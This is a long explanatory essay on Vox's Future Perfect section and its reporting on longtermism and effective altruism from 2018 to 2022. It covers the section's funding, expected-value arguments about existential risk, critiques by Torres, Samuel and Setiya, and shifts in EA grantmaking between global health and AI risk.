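# Vox's Future Perfect and longtermism, 2021 to 2022

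## Future Perfect and the idea of longtermism, to the end of 2021

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. Its writers cover global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other subjects, which they choose more for their importance than for their newsworthiness. The section opened on 15 October 2018 and took its outlook from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. In its early years the movement worked mostly on global poverty, with help from charity evaluators such as GiveWell. A growing part of it later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks today. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Future Perfect's writers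 reported on that shift, and some of them belonged to the movement.

### How the section began and who paid for it

Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent at Vox, and Ezra Klein, one of the site's founders, had been having the same argument since they both worked at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether some point of Senate procedure was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Kelsey Piper, one of the first staff writers at Vox's Future Perfect section, told this story in *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to effective altruists. In an anniversary newsletter, Matthews described the section as an answer to their old question of what they would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things, especially those that other outlets neglect.

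The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the launch with $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, an editor, and Sigal Samuel was writing for it within the first year. The grant freed the writers from depending on page views. Piper said that articles on global health and development rarely reached more than about 10,000 loyal readers, while one of hers on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days. She thought the section would probably have moved towards AI and plant-based meat without grants, because those subjects drew readers.

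Rockefeller did not renew its funding. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists the later donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation added a grant in August 2022. The team grew from four people to eight at the end of 2021.

Future Perfect's relationship to effective altruism was delicate from the start. Piper told her audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists but that Future Perfect was "not an EA project". She compared it to a sports desk, which starts from the assumption that its readers care about sports. If GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts, she said, Future Perfect would report it. She also said that the section would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, because readers, and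 possibly the writers, would then feel that it was less free. Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, described the section as "inspired by" effective altruism, the phrase it had always used, and added that most of the staff were not effective altruists.

The separation was partial. In the same talk, Piper asked whether Future Perfect was doing any good and, as the easiest measure, cited roughly $250,000 in 2018 donations from people who told GiveWell that Vox had prompted them, a kind of figure that few news desks track.

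Early critics did not press the point. Nieman Lab put its one doubt in the headline, and its reporter raised none about the grant. The more detailed complaint came from inside the movement, and its underlying charge was instead that Future Perfect was not faithful enough to effective altruism. In January 2019 kbog (2019), in *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*, told effective altruists that Piper's articles were generally worth sharing but that her colleagues' were uneven. kbog objected to Matthews's suggestion that a nuclear war could wipe out "much or all of humankind", which no model with realistic numbers of warheads supports, according to kbog, and to a profile of Kamala Harris whose author assumed that progressive criminal justice policy was good without asking what it had achieved. Part of the case failed when kbog learned that the main example, an essay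 on the ethics of killing baby Hitler, dated from 2015 and that Vox had only updated it. Some commenters also replied that a section merely inspired by effective altruism had no duty to be faithful to it.

### The case for longtermism

Longtermists start from three premises: future people count morally, and their suffering matters no less because they are born later; there may be very many of them; and people alive now can affect whether they live and how well. Barrett and Schmidt add in *Longtermist political philosophy* that there is reason to expect the world is doing too little for future people, because they, unlike most other groups, cannot press their own interests through politics or markets.

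The second premise involves numbers. Boing Boing (2015) quoted a calculation that Matthews had picked up from effective altruists: about 108 billion people have lived so far, and if humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, of which everyone who had lived by 2015 will make up 0.0036 percent.

The claim that future people count can mean two things, though. It can mean that a child born in 2300 has as good a claim to a livable planet as a child born today, which few people would deny. It can also mean that the world loses something whenever a person who would have had a good life never comes to exist. The arithmetic about extinction depends heavily on this second meaning, since people who never exist are not there to be harmed. Philosophers have argued over it for decades.

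Barrett and Schmidt distinguish weak longtermism, which makes the long-term future one of the key moral priorities of our time, from strong longtermism, which makes it the key priority. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, defend the strong version, arguing that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. In a passage quoted in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), they write that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers" and that in evaluating an action one can often ignore, at least at first, all its effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

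They reach this conclusion through expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If 10^14 people are still to come, a modest figure by longtermist standards, then cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) has an expected gain of 10^6, or a million lives. Hardly anything a donor can fund for people alive today matches that, provided that the probability is meaningful.

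### Matthews's objection, and the wizard

Matthews had met this way of reasoning three years before the section opened. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reported on Effective Altruism Global, a conference held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August that year. He praised the movement for saving lives and for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he found it very white, very male and full of tech workers, and he saw it turning from global poverty towards computer science research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

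The figures behind that phrase came from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term "existential risk". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), quoted Matthews's account of them at length. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Give that estimate a 1 percent chance of being right, and 10^50 expected lives remain. Now cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The expected gain is 10^30 lives. (Bostrom's own gloss, a hundred billion times a billion lives, comes to only 10^20, so he undersold his sum by a factor of ten billion. It makes no difference to the argument.)

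Matthews made two objections. The first was that nobody knows whether a $1,000 donation to an AI risk charity cuts the odds of doom by something like 10^-17 or something like 10^-66. On the first figure the donor saves 10^35 expected lives, and on the second practically none. The second objection was that the reasoning could "defend just about anything". In his example, a wizard says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying, but with 10^52 lives at stake, even a minute chance that he is honest makes the $10 a bargain. Matthews noted that Bostrom himself calls this kind of scenario Pascal's Mugging. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post, was still recirculating the wizard passage six years later.

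Alexander disputed the numbers, writing that nothing is ever as unlikely as 10^-66. As an example, he combined a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bombing, a tied presidential election and two lottery wins in a row, and the probability was still only as low as 10^-65. This is a good answer to the complaint about precision, but it seems to make the wizard harder to deal with. If honest probabilities never get that small, neither does the probability that he is telling the truth, and he keeps the $10. Alexander granted that arguments of this type are shaky and said that the AI risk movement seldom used them, but Matthews remembered the weekend differently.

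The better reply is that the odds aren't tiny. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointed out that Matthews had given no argument for putting the chance of useful AI safety research (work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) below one in a hundred. Matthews had given his doubts only one paragraph, saying that AI might prove impossible and that intelligence alone might not give a machine power over people. Carey replied that intelligence is what gave humans power over animals. At odds like one in a hundred, nobody needs 10^52 future people to justify the work, and the dispute becomes an ordinary one about evidence. Matthews later became much more sympathetic to concerns about AI, as the title of *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) suggests.

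Matthews (2019) introduced Future Perfect's subscribers to "long-termism" in *The case for caring about the year 3000*, a newsletter essay of 17 December. He called it an intellectual trend, and would have called it an ideology if its advocates would not have minded. His summary was close to the strong version of the idea. He wrote that if consequences are part of what makes actions good or bad, then whether an action is good or bad depends mostly on its consequences hundreds or thousands of years from now.

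### Samuel on future generations

Future Perfect's fullest treatment of longtermism before 2022 was Samuel's *What we owe to future generations* (2021), which Vox published on 2 July. Samuel, who wrote much more critically about longtermism a year later, built the article around Greaves. The quotations below come from Pablo's *How to be a good ancestor* (2021), a post of excerpts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

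Greaves compared distance in time to distance in space. She hoped most reasonable people would agree that pain on the other side of the world matters as much as pain here. Similarly, she argued, it would be strange to care less about a child who will suffer terribly in 300 years just because of the date, if the suffering is completely predictable and you could do as much about it as about the suffering of a child today.

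Samuel showed that courts and governments had begun to act on a similar idea independently of Oxford. In April 2021 Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled against expanding the cement industry in parts of Punjab, and the presiding justice wrote that the court's decisions "also adjudicate upon the rights of the future generations". In *Juliana v. United States* (2015), 21 young Americans sued their government over its failure to confront climate change. Several Indigenous communities weigh a decision by its effect on people seven generations on, a practice that inspired the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo to found a movement called Future Design. Samuel also listed government offices for the long term in Sweden, Wales and the United Arab Emirates. These examples support the moderate claim, and none of them required judges or officials to believe that the year 3000 matters more than the present.

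Greaves's thought experiment assumes that people know what will help, which is the hardest part. Samuel objected that people cannot reliably foresee the effects of their actions one year ahead, let alone a thousand, and that any good they do may fade within decades. Greaves agreed that this is often true, and that people suffer from "moral cluelessness" about where their actions lead. She suggested looking for exceptions, actions with "lock-in", whose effects persist for an extremely long time. The article's examples were careers spent establishing national or international norms on carbon emissions, nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

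Lock-in addresses the worry that an action's effects will fade. It does less to address cluelessness about whether those effects will be good, because a mistaken rule can last as long as a wise one. Samuel's assurance that such work is "almost certain to do good" needs more argument than the excerpts give it. Predicting what will last is also hard. A reader of Pablo's post noted that Sweden's ministry for the future existed only from 2014 to 2016.

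Greaves told Samuel that she felt awful whenever she walked past a homeless person, knowing that her support was going to longtermist causes instead. She still thought she was doing the right thing. She thought people should stay gripped by present suffering while recognising that limited resources could do something more important elsewhere.

### Torres and a reply

The same month, the philosopher Émile Torres published a far more hostile account in Current Affairs, calling longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and likening it to a secular religion. Torres followed with a more comprehensive essay in Aeon.

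Torres's main example was climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to existential risk research, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. Torres argued that such rankings follow from measuring every disaster against trillions of possible lives, which also allowed Bostrom to describe the collapse of global civilisation, if humanity later recovered, as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres illustrated the expected value calculation with a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the chance that 10^14 people will one day exist. On Torres's reading, Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to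 choose between them.

The essay also quoted the 2013 doctoral thesis of the longtermist Nick Beckstead. He wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more. Torres took this as support for white supremacy. Torres also reported that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint projects under pressure from longtermists.

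One longtermist replied to both essays at length, and the reply is strong on the quotations. In the original, Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four" begins with "for standard utilitarians", and Bostrom is not one. Right after the phrase "small misstep", he suggests that perhaps we should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Beckstead was writing about side effects, not the worth of the people saved, and as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year he gave thousands of dollars to charities fighting global poverty. On climate change, the longtermist replied that the movement asks where the next dollar does the most good. Philanthropists already gave $5 billion to $9 billion a year to the climate cause, while all longtermist causes together received about $200 million.

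The two writers were partly arguing about different views. Torres attacked strong longtermism, while the defender argued that the long-term future is *a* key priority, a claim the button example does not refute. The defender had a weaker answer to the charge that mattered most to Torres, that stakes this large could one day be used to excuse terrible harm. The defender replied that longtermists tend to be careful people, many of them vegetarians and regular donors, and that several had written about the danger of taking expected-value reasoning to extremes. The defender conceded that it was an open question whether longtermism is more prone to such abuse than other ideologies.

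## Summer 2022: did money and attention leave global health for AI?

The longtermist who answered Torres in 2021 estimated that all longtermist causes together received about $200 million a year. That figure was soon out of date. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, which Sam Bankman-Fried had started with colleagues from his cryptocurrency businesses, opened its Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. By 30 June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Matthews wrote about the new wealth in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, which Vox published on 8 August 2022.

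He opened with two examples of travel funding. Before his first EA Global conference, in 2015, he asked the organisers to cover his flight and hotel. They were short of cash, and he felt ashamed for asking people who wanted to spend their money on malaria nets. In 2021 Bankman-Fried's foundation offered 10 to 25 effective altruists a trip to the Bahamas, housing for up to six months and $10,000 each.

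### Two fortunes

Matthews wrote that the movement had roughly $26.6 billion behind it. That is the sum of two fortunes, $12.8 billion for Bankman-Fried and $13.8 billion for Tuna and Moskovitz, who made their money from Facebook. The figure leaves out every other donor and counts all of these three people's wealth as money they would give away. Their wealth also changed quickly. By Bloomberg's estimate, Bankman-Fried's fell from $25.9 billion on 29 March to $8.1 billion on 30 June and then partly recovered, while Moskovitz's had peaked at $29 billion the year before. In a tweet that Sempere (2022) reproduced, Moskovitz said Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was close but left out about $3 billion already in foundations.

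Matthews also cited a much larger estimate, $46 billion, made in July 2021 by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd counted $22.5 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz, $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX and about $7 billion from everyone else. He warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion and that FTX could lose 80 percent of its value in a crash. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, so the roughly $20 billion gap between them isn't the amount the movement lost in a year. The total for the two big donor groups alone fell from $39 billion to $26.6 billion, or about a third.

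But most of this money was not being given away. Todd thought the movement was giving about $420 million a year, around 1 percent of what it had. Matthews reported that Open Philanthropy had made over $480 million in longtermist grants since 2015. By then, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation had listed more than $1.7 billion in grants of all kinds. If the two counts cover the same grants, a little over a quarter of the money went to longtermist causes.

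*2022 September EA Updates* (2022), a round-up from the same summer, supports the same conclusion. It broke down 112 recent Open Philanthropy grants, which by coincidence also totalled $132 million. Farm animals received $47.3 million and human health $37.7 million. AI risk, biosecurity and a category labelled longtermism together received $16.2 million, or 12 percent. One batch of grants can be unrepresentative, but this one suggests that Open Philanthropy had not abandoned present-day causes.

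The Future Fund, by contrast, gave all of its money, at least in theory, to longtermist goals, and it was spending about six times as much per month as Open Philanthropy had averaged on such causes since 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. If he had kept up anything like that pace, longtermist grants would soon have exceeded the rest.

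The new wealth also changed the role of ordinary donors. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, and his wife Julia Wise earned $782,158 in 2021 and donated $400,000. Open Philanthropy gave more than $440 million that year, over a thousand times as much. Kaufman left Google to work on detecting new pandemics through wastewater, partly because he thought the movement now had enough money that direct work mattered more than donations.

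### Why Matthews changed his mind about AI but kept buying bed nets

Matthews based his case for longtermism on a calculation by the economist Max Roser. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humanity roughly 800,000 more. If the population settles at 11 billion and people live to 88 on average, about 125 million people will be born each year, or 100 trillion over 800,000 years. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so by this calculation 99.9 percent of the people who will ever live are yet to be born.

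These assumptions are far more modest than the ones behind Bostrom's 10^52 lives, which had put Matthews off in 2015. The conclusion would also hold if Roser's total were a hundred times too high, since nearly 90 percent of all the people who will ever live would still be unborn. Matthews added a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing.

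That argument supports preventing extinction, but it doesn't by itself favour AI over nuclear weapons or pandemics. In 2015 Matthews had thought superintelligent AI was a fantasy of people who read too much science fiction. He now wrote that he had been wrong "for a silly reason". He said that AI had improved too quickly to ignore, and that even unintelligent systems could do great damage when people gave them too much control.

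He cited a 2022 survey in which leading AI researchers gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass humans at all tasks by 2059. (His next lines seem to refer to an older survey, since he says the poll came before some of the biggest advances of the previous five years and gives his age in 2061 instead of 2059.) Prominent forecasts have since moved much closer. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Digg reported in November 2026 that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half. These are the views of two founders of one laboratory, and neither man's definition is quite the one used in the 2022 survey, but their dates are about three decades earlier.

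Matthews took AI risk seriously, but he had much less faith that anyone knew what to do about it, and he was not persuaded to fund work on it. He worried about "sign uncertainty", a reasonable chance that a grant makes things worse. Simply not knowing which approach works would not have stopped him, since a donor can fund several and see.

His example was Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was meant to help create conditions for good technical research on AI safety. OpenAI went on to build the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. Matthews wrote that "we just don't know" whether the grant made AI safer or sped up the technology that worried the donors.

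This is a better objection than his 2015 complaint that nobody knew how much a donation would cut the risk. A longtermist can answer that complaint by pointing to the size of the stakes, but that reply doesn't work here. Suppose a grant has probability *p* of lowering the risk by some amount and probability 1 − *p* of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is then 2*p* − 1 times that amount. When *p* is one half, the expected benefit is zero however many people the future holds, and when *p* is lower, a bigger future makes the grant worse.

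However, the objection holds only if the odds are close to even. At *p* = 0.6, a fifth of the benefit remains, which could still be enormous. Matthews gave no estimate of his own. The OpenAI grant is also an unusually awkward case, because the recipient was building what the donor feared. A grant to stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic seems much less likely to backfire.

Matthews kept giving to bed nets because, he said, he knew "for sure" that they helped. That claim is reasonable over a few years, since researchers have run trials of bed nets and counted the lives saved. But he can't be sure of the effects over centuries, and Greaves's point about moral cluelessness applies to bed nets too. His choice makes most sense for someone who gives extra weight to effects that people can check.

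### A seat in Congress

Matthews also worried about politics. A charity can buy bed nets whatever Congress does, but preventing a catastrophe from AI or an engineered virus requires laws, so longtermists need politicians more than malaria charities do. The movement's donors were already politically active. Tuna and Moskovitz spent $20 million supporting the Democrats in 2016 and nearly $50 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy was the main funder of groups that pressed the Federal Reserve to give more weight to unemployment.

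In 2022, Carrick Flynn, a longtime effective altruist who had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, ran for Congress in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a political group that Bankman-Fried largely financed, spent $10 million supporting him. Before Flynn lost, Willamette Week, a local newspaper, ran a cover story presenting the campaign as an attempt by a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas to buy a seat.

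Matthews thought the plan "made perfect sense" to anyone inside the movement, because pandemics and AI safety had few champions in Congress and Flynn cared about little else. He also saw how it looked to people in Oregon when Bankman-Fried paid for a candidate's campaign while testifying to Congress about how it should regulate his industry. Matthews called the episode "a big optical blunder", which understates the problem, because voters had no way to tell whether a donor wanted fewer pandemics, friendlier regulators, or both.

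Matthews ended by admitting that he found it hard to write dispassionately about a movement that had changed his life. He was proud of what it had done and feared that its heavy dependence on a few very rich people could bring it down. The article disclosed Bankman-Fried's grant to Future Perfect.

### Piper says there is enough for everyone

The global health work that critics feared losing had achieved a lot. MacAskill told Matthews that the Against Malaria Foundation had raised $460 million, largely because GiveWell recommended it, and had saved on the order of 100,000 lives. Later in August, as MacAskill's book on longtermism came out, Piper addressed this worry in *Caring about the future doesn’t mean ignoring the present* (2022).

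She agreed with longtermists that people not yet born should be a key priority. But she wrote that if effective altruists stopped helping people alive today, they would be doing "an obvious and immediate harm", and she would find it hard to be sure the movement was good overall. As evidence that this wasn't happening, she cited a GiveWell chart showing that effective altruists had given more to global health and development than ever before while longtermism was getting so much attention.

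GiveWell raised $595 million in 2021, up from $293 million in 2020, and GiveWell (2022) announced that it had directed over $500 million to charities, the most in its history. Piper concluded that it was a mistake to think global health charities "have to fight with AI and biosecurity charities for limited resources". Most Americans give little to charity and do not choose careers with global problems in mind, so a more prominent movement brings in new people, who each decide which of its causes to support. She thought the movement was very far from the point where it could grow only by moving people from one cause to another.

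Piper admitted that effective altruism might have grown even faster without what she called the "weird stuff", but she said this was hard to demonstrate and didn't fully believe it. Readers on the EA Forum replied that this was the central question. The most detailed reply came from jtm, who worked full-time on reducing existential risk. He or she thought that longtermism was clearly causing the harm Piper described, because money and people devoted to the future were not available for the present, and that the important question was whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

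GiveWell could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without longtermism. To show that the causes don't compete, jtm argued, Piper would have to say whether, without longtermism, the big donors would still have followed effective altruism, GiveWell's charities would have received more, and more people would have spent their careers on poverty and animal suffering. jtm guessed yes to all three and asked for evidence that longtermism had brought new donors to present-day causes. Matthews's article gives some support to the first guess. Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell's founders in 2011, when GiveWell had just settled on recommending global health charities, so their giving to health did not depend on an interest in the far future.

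Another commenter objected to Piper's use of the word "harm", arguing that if moving money from bed nets to AI safety is a harm, then so is moving it from a local homeless shelter to bed nets, which effective altruists had been recommending for years. On this view, the movement should drop global health if doing so would do more good. The commenter wished Piper had given reasons to keep it, such as that health projects might do as much good as anything longtermists fund, or that they might teach the movement how to get things done and earn it trust.

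### Where the money went

Much of the growth in Piper's chart came from a single funder. Good Ventures (2021), the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, up from $100 million the year before. According to an early estimate that GiveWell prepared for its board, the total from all other donors rose from $136 million to about $240 million. Roughly two-thirds of the increase therefore came from Tuna and Moskovitz. They were also the largest source of longtermist grants until FTX arrived, so global health and AI could compete for their budget. The growth from other donors fits Piper's account better, and a rise of more than 70 percent in one year is impressive.

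In 2021, at least, GiveWell had more money than global health projects it thought good enough, so AI was not what held the field back. GiveWell advised Open Philanthropy to keep $110 million of that $300 million for later, as Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* reported. The alternatives were to fund programmes below its standard for cost-effectiveness or to pass the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.

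Good Ventures had tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. GiveWell (2023) reported raising slightly more in 2022 than in 2021. But in October 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised $300 million for 2023 to 2025, or $100 million a year. The table combines GiveWell's early estimates for 2020 and 2021 with later figures from *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors* and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

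| Year | Raised by GiveWell ($ million) | From Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 236 | 100 | 136 |
| 2021 | 540 | 300 | 240 |
| 2023 | 355 | 100 | 255 |
| 2024 | 415 | 108 | 307 |
| 2025 | 616 | 100 | 516 |

A year after Piper wrote, GiveWell's income had dropped by about 40 percent from its final 2021 total, almost entirely because its biggest donor gave less. This does not prove that the money went to AI, since Moskovitz's fortune had halved by the summer of 2022, which could explain a smaller gift without any change in priorities. But the drop does undermine Piper's 2022 claim that there was "plenty of passion — and money — to go around". By February 2024, she was telling newsletter subscribers that highly effective charities "remain badly in need of more funding" (Piper 2024).

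The recovery since then has come from other donors, as Piper partly predicted. In 2025 they gave more than twice as much as in 2021, and GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Piper reasoned that a growing movement would keep bringing in new people, but the number of identified donors giving through GiveWell fell from about 41,900 in 2021 to 35,100 in 2025. Gifts of $1 million or more, from 39 donors, made up nearly three-quarters of the money these other donors sent through GiveWell in 2025. The record $616 million in 2025 also bought less than the $595 million in 2021, because prices in the United States rose by almost a fifth between those years.

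The figures for the movement as a whole are less reliable. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, combined several funders' grant databases, adjusted for inflation, and at first reported that AI and other longtermist priorities were crowding out funding for global health. Readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more in 2025 than the post had assumed, and that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco withdrew some of the conclusions. With more funders included, GiveWell's grants looked steady but were not keeping pace with effective altruist funding overall.

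The figures up to 2024 are more reliable. One commenter calculated from them that global health grants fell by 9 percent between 2022 and 2024, while longtermist grants fell by 13 percent and animal welfare grants by 23 percent. Another replied that global health had lost the most in dollars. Neither comparison shows longtermism growing at the expense of everything else. The databases Jacco lists don't include FTX, and Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared in November 2022, so longtermist money probably fell by more than these figures show. The shift was clearer within Open Philanthropy's grants, where AI received more than in earlier years and other catastrophic risks received about the same.

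Careers may have shifted toward longtermism more than money did. Another reader of Piper's article had the impression that most of the movement's money went to present-day causes and most of its careers to longtermist ones, though neither majority was large. This split would suit both, since longtermist projects lacked staff and health charities lacked funds. Todd's 2021 figures are consistent with this. He saw far more money than capable people in longtermist work and was much less sure that the same was true of global health. He advised young people to consider other paths before earning to give, and said he would often value one more good grantmaker or project founder above a donor giving $10 million a year. Advice like this steers talented graduates elsewhere without cutting the malaria budget, so a chart of donations to GiveWell would not show its effect.

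## What We Owe the Future and the section's critique of longtermism, August to October 2022

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and brought longtermism, a word he had coined five years earlier, to a mass audience. He defends the moderate version of the view, which treats the far future as one important moral concern among others. He proposes improving that future by reducing existential risks and by improving society's values before something fixes them in place for a very long time. His main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks depended on a fairly small group of campaigners and would not have come about through economic change alone.

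MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* received unusual publicity for a work of moral philosophy. On 2 August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". The book became a bestseller, and Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, listed a New Yorker profile, a Time cover and an appearance on The Daily Show among the coverage. Scott Alexander joked in *Book Review* that people write books as an excuse for a public relations campaign, and that by this standard MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

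Others were more critical of the campaign. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) treated marketing and brand management as central to the movement, and reviewers in Democracy complained in *The long long long run* that public relations had softened the argument. This complaint had some basis, since MacAskill told Samuel that he was "sympathetic" to strong longtermism and thought it was probably right, but the book mostly presents the weaker claim.

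### Three stations

Samuel interviewed MacAskill for the most critical article on longtermism that Future Perfect had yet run. Samuel (2022), in *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, published on 6 September, started from a joke among effective altruists, who ask each other where they get off "the train to Crazy Town". She gave the line three stations:

- Weak longtermism: the long-term future matters more than people currently allow, and we should do more to help it.
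- Strong longtermism: the long-term future matters more than anything else and should be the top priority.
- "Galaxy-brain" longtermism: because it matters more than anything else, we should take big risks to make it utopian as well as to make sure it exists.

Samuel thought that anyone who worries about climate change is probably already at the first station, and that many critics attacked MacAskill's book as if it defended the second or third. She found the confusion understandable, because the same ideas lead from each station to the next. MacAskill said that the thought of powerful people going further than he intended "terrifies me", and that he did not want the public to think of longtermism as Elon Musk's worldview.

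She had also compared two versions of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, in which Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong view. The September 2019 version included the advice about ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years, which the June 2021 revision leaves out. (Torres quoted the passage in Current Affairs a month after the revision dropped it.) When Samuel asked why it had been removed, MacAskill said he and Greaves feared it was "misleading" to the public. She replied in print that it accurately describes where the argument leads.

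She seems to be right, because much of the idea remains in drier language. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, say that where their thesis holds, people can start by comparing their options on far-future effects alone. They did make two substantive changes to the presentation. They now apply the thesis to "the most important decision situations" instead of "a wide class" of them, and they state outright that they do not think the available near-future benefits are small in absolute terms.

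### Long odds

Samuel then set out three objections to the strong view, beginning with its reliance on expected value. She took her example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who reviewed the book for the Boston Review. Setiya (2022), in *The New Moral Mathematics*, imagined a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of human extinction by 0.0001 percent, which amounts to a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 8 trillion lives. The expected value of the second option is

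8,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives.

That is eight times the value of saving a million people for certain, so a person who follows expected value must let the million die. In 999,999 cases out of a million, their deaths will have saved no one. Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. Samuel thought expected value worked well for casino gambling but was the wrong tool for this choice.

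MacAskill answered that he wouldn't endorse longtermism either if it depended on "vanishingly small probabilities of enormous amounts of value". He pointed to AI researchers who expect AI to surpass human intelligence within decades and put the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe at 5 percent. On that estimate, he said, a person is more likely to die from an AI catastrophe than in a car crash. He also thought there was a sizable chance of pandemics much worse than Covid-19.

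But 5 percent is the chance that the catastrophe happens, and what a donor needs to know is the chance that a donation prevents it. Greaves and MacAskill deal with this in their revised paper. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million, so a society that spends the billion is not being fanatical either. For one person giving $10,000, the same rate yields a chance of one in ten billion, and here they admit that the case is less clear. (They derive this last figure from a budget of $10 billion, which would actually give one in a hundred billion.)

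By this standard, Setiya's one in a million is not an especially small probability. The example is disturbing mainly because a million people are certain to die, whereas a cyclist gives up almost nothing by wearing a helmet.

Refusing all such gambles also has a drawback, which Greaves and MacAskill explain with a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In a series of bets, the first offers a modest benefit for certain, and each later bet has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far bigger prize. If each bet is better than the one before, then the last, with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the certain benefit. Avoiding that conclusion requires accepting that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability, which also seems wrong. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible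 ways for their argument to fail, but they are inclined to distrust intuitions about very low odds.

In the paper, MacAskill leans towards accepting the long shots, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the interview that he would not endorse a view that needed them. Samuel replied that if longtermists take fanaticism as seriously as he did in the interview, they may act only on fairly large risks, which makes strong longtermism "surprisingly weak in practice". Her point is fair for individual donors but weaker for governments, whose budgets can change the odds by amounts that people take seriously in everyday life.

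### What nobody can foresee

Samuel had asked Greaves about the problem of cluelessness in 2021, and the answer was still to look for actions whose good effects get locked in. This time Samuel countered that if strong longtermists may back only projects that look good across most imaginable futures, they end up back at weak longtermism.

That doesn't quite follow. The restriction cuts the number of projects a longtermist can support, but it doesn't determine how the remaining ones rank against malaria prevention. If even one project passes the test, a strong longtermist will still put it first.

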